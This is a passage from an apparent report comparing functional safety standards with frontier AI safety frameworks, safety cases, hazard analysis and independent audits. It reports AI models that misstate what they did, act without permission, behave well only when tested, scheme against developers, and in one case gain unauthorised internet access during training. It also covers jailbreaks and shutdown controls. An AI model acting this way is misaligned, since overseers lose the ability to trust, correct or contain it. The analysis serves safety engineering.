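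The study lists five measures that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. A carmaker can test a model it has bought. Reward modelling is much harder, because it usually means training the model further on people's judgments of its answers, and mostly only the model's developer has the resources to do that. The carmaker could specify values by writing instructions into the model's prompt, but it would then be relying on the model to follow them.

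The researchers consider this treatment too superficial, but a carmaker may not need the concept to deal with a refusal to stop, because ISO 21448 classes the refusal as a functional insufficiency whatever its cause inside the model.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to treating alignment as safety. She considers value alignment a kind of system requirement because it describes what people want a system to do, whereas safety concerns harm to others, including harm from a system that does exactly what people want.

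In her example, a system requirement for a driverless car is to get into the correct lane for a turn. A safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that obeyed "Stop here please" in the middle of a motorway would do what the driver intended but endanger everyone behind it.

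The distinction is less sharp under ISO/PAS 8800's definition, which includes human values as well as intent, because most people value avoiding collisions. But Khlaaf is right that a longer section on alignment couldn't replace a hazard analysis.

### An operational design domain for each use

Khlaaf's main proposal addresses the lack of a bounded use, a bigger obstacle for the chat service than for the car. Under TR 5469, developers typically define the operational domain "as precisely as possible", either as a range of inputs or as a profile of real use. If the specification is vague, even a tolerable level of safety becomes hard to define, because it isn't clear what the safety function has to do. When a system's use is unbounded, someone therefore has to set a boundary before developers can apply TR 5469's methods.

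Khlaaf would set one by giving each use of a general-purpose model its own operational design domain. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. Her description of a domain has five parts:

- the field of application, such as health or law
- the people involved, from users to those who label the training data
- the part of the system through which harm could arise
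- protected characteristics, such as age or disability
- the assets at stake, such as data or money

Assessors look for hazards in each combination of these. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, reduce the risk, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the field is health and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is a classifier that misses skin cancer on non-white skin because its training data didn't represent those patients properly. A test of the model's general abilities could easily fail to detect this.

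The proposal suits a hospital that wants to use a model for one task, but it is much harder to apply to a public chat service. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 fields and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 combinations before assessors consider anything else. Assessors could dismiss many of these quickly, but she requires a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and customers will find uses that nobody listed.

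A domain also needs enforcement. A driverless car can check its map and the weather before it sets off. A chat service whose domain excludes medical advice has to recognise every medical question, including one presented as a scene in a novel. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot enforce the domain.

Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of harm outside the scope of her paper because researchers haven't yet developed the methods needed to estimate it. Likelihood is one of the two inputs to every risk rating, so assessors would have to guess it. Her list of users and agents, written in March 2023, contains only people. An assessor who followed it today would have to add AI agents that act on their own.

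### Deliberate misuse by third parties

TR 5469 can cover misuse by criminals without any change to its wording. It describes risk assessment as covering "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and its definitions don't limit that term to careless users. A company whose framework addresses biological attacks would struggle to argue that they are unforeseeable.

The section on malicious inputs, however, mainly concerns people who attack the AI system. For inputs that break the software itself, TR 5469 refers to existing security standards. Existing standards aren't sufficient against inputs that leave the software intact but make the model give a wrong answer, as when an attacker puts a carefully designed sticker on an object. TR 5469 describes countermeasures against these, such as training the model on manipulated inputs, and cites cases in which some defences failed. It also sometimes allows developers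 to omit protection if the only possible victims are the attackers themselves.

A jailbreak resembles the sticker because it makes a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. But some dangerous requests need no trick, and a model that answers them correctly has made no error for these countermeasures to prevent. TR 5469 offers partial help against attacks on a model, but its section on malicious inputs offers almost none against people who use a working model as a weapon. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on preventing misuse in the field, which ISO groups with guidance on safe operation, but the document applies to vehicles.

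Khlaaf treats a security threat as one type of hazard, so engineers could extend an ordinary hazard analysis to include attackers. They would then face a conflict, which TR 5469 points out, between resistance to attack and functional safety. A car that ignores suspicious commands is harder to hijack, but it may also ignore a genuine request to stop.

### Harm that is not physical

TR 5469's definition of harm excludes discrimination, loss of privacy and political manipulation unless they damage health, property or the environment. The definition still covers some of the main dangers that the frontier frameworks address, including deaths from biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. It could also cover a chatbot making a user's mental illness worse, because it includes damage to health.

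Khlaaf's severity scale shows how a standard could cover more kinds of harm. The second-highest of its four grades includes manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm. But the highest grade starts at a single death, so a fatal car crash and a pandemic would receive the same rating. The scale would need more grades at the top to be useful for frontier models.

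### Missing failure statistics

Where engineers can't prove that an AI function is correct, TR 5469 has them derive an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system. They then choose how much test data to use based on that rate and, after release, use incident statistics as further evidence.

This could work for a chat service's everyday mistakes. If 1 in 10,000 medical conversations contained a dangerous dose, the developer could find many cases by checking a large sample.

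For deliberate attacks, by contrast, suppose that 1,000 people a day each try once to get dangerous help from the service, and that one success every 100 years is tolerable (both figures are invented). The safeguards can fail on at most 1 attempt in about 37 million to meet that target. By the same reasoning as for the robot arm, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 110 million independent attempts without a failure.

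This target would look easy on the scale of safety integrity levels (SILs), because one failure every 100 years of continuous use falls in the band for SIL 1, the least strict grade. The grade depends on the time between failures, not on how many attackers the safeguards have to stop in that time.

Real attempts also aren't independent, because attackers can share any weakness they find. One successful jailbreak might lead to thousands more before the developer blocks it. TR 5469's statistical methods could be extended to a chatbot's accidents, but they would give little support to a claim about rare, deliberate catastrophes.

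### Models that behave differently under test

All of this testing assumes that a system behaves the same in use as in the test. If the robot arm's network had recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result, even 15,000 demands without a miss would be little evidence of how it would behave on the factory floor.

The closest problem TR 5469 discusses is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. In its example, a system rewarded for detecting people with a moving camera learns to follow them so that it is always detecting someone, and may miss critical events elsewhere. One remedy is an independent system that checks whether the first has earned its reward. This helps when the goal is badly chosen, but a model that behaved well only while being checked could fool the checker too.

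Under TR 5469's advice on simulators, developers can argue that a simulator is realistic partly because human observers can't tell its output from reality. A frontier model might notice differences that people miss, so a future standard could usefully extend this advice by requiring developers to measure whether the model can tell a test from real use.

The highest level on TR 5469's scale of automation is a system that can modify its goals or its operating domain without outside oversight. The accompanying text advises great care before systems that adapt over time are used at levels A to C. The classification table is stricter, since it limits levels A1 to C to AI that learns only during development.

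That limit would exclude a model that acquired new goals through further training while in use, but not necessarily a frontier model whose weights never change. Such a model can still pursue different aims from one conversation to the next, depending on the instructions and documents it reads.

For the car, a supervision function offers some protection against both problems, because ordinary software can limit the car's speed and keep it a safe distance from other vehicles, whatever the planner is trying to do and whether or not it behaved differently in the test. The chat service has no similar physical quantity to limit, so a supervisor would have to judge what each answer means and what the user might do with it.

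## Whether frontier frameworks could cover accidents and adopt safety cases

Functional safety standards are poorly suited to a public chat service, and frontier frameworks are poorly suited to a carmaker's pedestrian detector. The detector isn't a frontier model under SB 53 because training it takes far fewer computing operations than the law's threshold.

If the carmaker followed OpenAI's framework anyway, it would test whether the detector could help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or speed up AI research. The detector can do none of these, so it would be below every threshold, and the carmaker could release it without safeguards whether the detector missed one pedestrian in 1,000 or all of them.

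OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability would also exclude road accidents. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. The risk that a detector misses a pedestrian is plausible and measurable, and a death can't be undone. But cars killed pedestrians before they had detectors, so the risk isn't net new, and one death is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. With the invented figures from the start of the report, a fleet of a million cars would hit about 10,000 people a year. Even if that total counts as severe, it doesn't come from any capability that OpenAI tracks.

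### What a framework would have to add

To cover the detector, a framework would need the hazards of a stated use, the detector's error rate, the number of people exposed to its errors, and a tolerable level of risk. In the same illustration, a fleet of 100,000 cars hits 1,000 people a year when the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If hitting 100 people a year were tolerable, the detector could miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000.

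Unlike a capability threshold, this limit would apply to only one product. In a driverless taxi, the detector could miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000, because there would be no driver to brake in time after nine out of ten misses.

A company could write all this into its framework, but engineers would then have to do a new analysis for each product, as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 already expect of carmakers. At present, one framework covers every model a company releases, and the company can apply it without knowing what its customers will build. It would be simpler for the framework to require whoever builds the product to follow the relevant standard.

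Frontier frameworks could more easily cover accidents in a developer's own products, such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine, because the developer knows how the products are used and has the data. In 2025, however, OpenAI narrowed its framework by moving persuasion into other policies.

OpenAI has since held back a model for reasons that its capability thresholds don't measure. In September 2026, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to press reports quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. An engineer could call this behavior a functional insufficiency, since nothing had broken.

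### Three arguments for a frontier model

Frontier developers have also begun to borrow the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, use "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", which is close to the definition in the automotive standards. The arguments that support this claim are less familiar to engineers:

- Inability. The model couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so.
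- Safeguards. The model might be able to cause the harm, but monitoring, access limits and other measures prevent it.
- Alignment. The model could cause the harm but reliably acts as its developers intend.

The first argument, that a model is unable to cause the harm, stops working as models improve. Claude Opus 5.5 reached Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical cyber level, so their developers can no longer use this argument for the dangers those thresholds cover.

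Each argument can fail in a different way. Testers may underestimate the model's abilities, attackers may find a way around the safeguards, or the model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Alignment also gives limited protection if the weights are stolen, because the thief could retrain the model.

Developers were already using arguments of the third kind in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Anthropic's policy, which required an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The company had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

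### An inability argument in claims and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as an example of a claim. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't carry out a cyberattack on a power grid. Its case might depend on these four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
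|---|---|---|
| 1. Every realistic attack requires breaking into a protected network | Records of past attacks and a review by security experts | There is another route that nobody has listed |
| 2. A model that can't solve the test tasks can't break into such a network | Experts' results on the test tasks and on realistic networks | The model is good at the real task but bad at the simpler test |
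| 3. The model can't solve the test tasks | Results from many attempts with good tools | The testers used weaker methods than an attacker would, or the model held back |
| 4. Attackers can't make the model much more capable while the case applies | Tests of retrained versions and checks on the security of the weights | Someone builds better tools or steals the weights |

The second claim connects the tests to the real danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for leaving out this kind of reasoning. The framework presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument linking the evidence to the claim.

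The third claim is hard to establish by counting failures. Even 300 independent failures in a row would show only that the model rarely succeeds, not that it can't, and an attacker can keep trying.

Lee and colleagues point out that an AI safety case can also go out of date quickly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and new prompts, tools or fine-tuning can change them. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes, so a hospital, for example, could be using a different model the day after it finishes its safety case. They propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements, much as UL 4600 does with safety performance indicators.

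### The critique from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that frontier developers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the engineering behind it. Developers who don't use the methods that made safety cases useful in other industries can't cite success in those industries as a reason to adopt safety cases.

Their main objection is that many frontier safety cases start too late, when the developer justifies releasing a finished model because tests found no unacceptable danger. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and flying it without a crash is only part of the evidence. For a frontier model, the comparable decisions include which texts to remove from the training data and whether to use a design whose reasoning people can't read. The safety case should cover these decisions and continue until the developer withdraws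 the model.

Feakins and colleagues also question the focus on catastrophes. They ask whether a model pursuing the wrong goal is a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage. In ordinary safety engineering, it would be a hazard regardless of the size of the possible harm, which would instead affect how much engineers did to control it.

An example safety case for a frontier system starts with the goal that the system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. One branch covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Both branches need evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

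For the weapons branch, they describe how a developer might reduce the risk in stages. It can't remove all the dangerous knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, it adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more.

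It is still unclear how much remaining risk is acceptable. The paper cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming in tests, in which a model secretly works against its developers' aims, from over 10% to under 1%. To judge whether 1% is acceptable, a developer would need to know how often the tested situations occur in real use and how much harm would follow. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that deriving safety requirements is among the hardest parts of making a safety case for advanced AI.

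Two of their suggestions need more work. They compare AI Safety Levels with safety integrity levels, but Anthropic does not specify a failure rate for its ASL-3 protections. They also suggest using ALARP where the severity of an existential catastrophe appears infinite, but if the risk were infinite, no precaution would be too expensive. A developer would first have to assign the catastrophe a finite severity or set a separate limit on its probability.

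The criticism about timing fits the early proposals, which focused on release decisions, although some stated that developers could adapt them to training. None of the work on frontier safety cases that Feakins and colleagues list had been formally peer reviewed.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues, proposes a broader structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded: the argument covers safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, combines technical and social evidence, and builds on established safety practice. It starts from the whole system in its setting and includes the new dangers that a frontier model's abilities create.

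A medical assistant could therefore have one safety case with a branch for wrong doses and another for users who want help with a pathogen. This is a promising way to combine the risks covered by the standards and the frameworks. But the hospital and the model's developer would hold different parts of the evidence and would still have to agree on how much of each risk to accept.

### A systematic search for hazards

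A safety case can be well argued and still omit an important hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that frontier frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius tried Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method for finding both component failures and dangerous interactions between people, software and procedures.

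He applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to steal confidential code. Other AI models monitor the agent, a person checks suspicious work, and a team can shut the system down. STPA has four steps:

1. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they receive.
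3. For each control action, the analyst considers whether it could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short.
4. The analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action.

For the shutdown, the third step identifies four possible failures. The team might not stop the agent during a theft, might stop it when nothing is wrong, might stop it too late, or might keep it switched off for too long. Unnecessary or overlong shutdowns would mainly waste the company's research time, but a team that had raised several false alarms might hesitate during a real theft.

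Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. For example, a person checking the agent's work might approve something malicious, so a safety case that merely included a human check would be incomplete. The study is weaker evidence that STPA finds hazards missing from an existing safety case, because Mylius started with a ready-made list of 18 hazards and focused on one.

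One hazard on his list, an agent opening an unauthorised communication channel, later occurred at OpenAI. According to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026 through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

A small team can carry out STPA. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But STPA doesn't estimate how likely a loss is, so a developer would need other methods to decide whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

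### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be good enough to count as a safety case. This partly addresses the criticism about timing, since developers would have to make their safety argument before they finished the model.

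The documentation covers three kinds of protection. For alignment, developers look for training tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model recognises tests. For containment, they run the model in an isolated environment and repeatedly try to break out of it. For monitoring, they set a time limit for responding to priority alerts, and the run pauses automatically if no one responds in time.

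According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member must write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new security hole or other discovery could invalidate the case, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

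The dissent is a useful protection because it gives someone the job of finding reasons not to proceed. The vetoes also make approval harder, but the reviewers still need an agreed level of acceptable risk. Otherwise, two of them could both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious escape and disagree about whether to continue.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and public deployment. thezvi welcomes them but doubts that following all of them would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Safety engineers already learn from near misses in this way.

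OpenAI has since done some of this. In November, it announced that it had introduced safety cases alongside its reviews at each stage. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

One of its new controls closely resembles a traditional safety function. IT Home reports that a "control room" can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control room works independently of the research jobs, much as a robot's emergency stop is independent of the software that plans the robot's movements.

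OpenAI could set a failure target for this control without predicting everything a model might do. If 3,000 independent drills passed without a failure, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the stop failed less than once in 1,000 orders, within the SIL 3 band. But the protection also depends on noticing the danger. If the monitors missed 1 dangerous action in 20, the whole system would fail at least that often and would reach only SIL 1. An agent might also do serious damage within 35 seconds.

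By 1 December, OpenAI was proposing a similar duty for the whole industry. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross an agreed capability limit. InfoCom reports that the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people could monitor the model.

### Risk estimates under the EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a process closer to an engineering risk assessment. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The estimates can be numbers or qualitative ratings such as "moderate".

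Signatories normally decide what is acceptable by defining measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and they can add risk estimates. They must also allow a safety margin. A company could therefore comply without stating how many deaths a year it would accept, but it would have to explain its decision in more detail than many frameworks provide.

The EU's definition of systemic risk could include some harms that build up gradually, because the AI Act refers to negative effects on public health and safety that can spread "at scale across the value chain". But the risk must also be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk of a chatbot giving thousands of patients wrong doses might not qualify, because less capable chatbots make the same kind of mistake.

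OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in response to the Code. The framework covers OpenAI's released models, and its internal models in some cases where the risk comes from getting around oversight. OpenAI lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach. That standard describes how an organisation should manage its AI work but doesn't set failure rates, so using it wouldn't give OpenAI a figure for tolerable risk.

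### Independent checks on the developer's case

A developer that writes a safety case usually wants to release the model, and may look harder for evidence that supports the case than for evidence against it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, recommends that companies publish risk reports instead. Feakins and colleagues say his concern about how safety cases affect people's thinking resembles engineers' old worry about "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes.

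A safety case failed to prevent a fatal accident in 2006, when a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser also failed to do its job properly, so outside review does not guarantee that a safety case is sound.

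Supporters of independent auditing respond that outsiders can at least test the developer's claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying the work will complement its safety cases.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
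| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months, with restricted access to staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

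Transluce will also see safety case documentation. Apollo Research will test four claims that could support an alignment argument: training didn't encourage models to undermine control, strong tests don't make them try, they haven't tried during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The fourth claim affects how strongly the others support the argument, because a lack of observed attempts is much weaker evidence if models can hide their reasoning.

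Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessment teams' members and chooses which employees they can speak to. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees' conversations could reveal problems that the assessors didn't know to look for.

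OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Greater access would help, but auditors also need time. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

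An assessor's independence also depends on what it can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, in the Financial Express, suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold.

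thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor could confirm that a monitor worked well in tests without finding out whether managers had ignored its alerts. Courts may examine some of this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, alleging that about 80 incidents showed a loss of control.

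Even a thorough audit may not apply to the model that people are using. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders can't confirm that the released system is the one that was audited. She compares this with operating systems whose components have hash values, digital fingerprints that change if the software is altered. A similar fingerprint for a model could show that its weights had changed, but auditors would also have to check its instructions, tools and safeguards.

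Auditors also need a level of acceptable risk to judge the evidence against. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. If the body set common risk limits, an auditor could fail a model that its developer considered safe enough. But if the companies controlled the body, they would still be choosing the limits for their own models.
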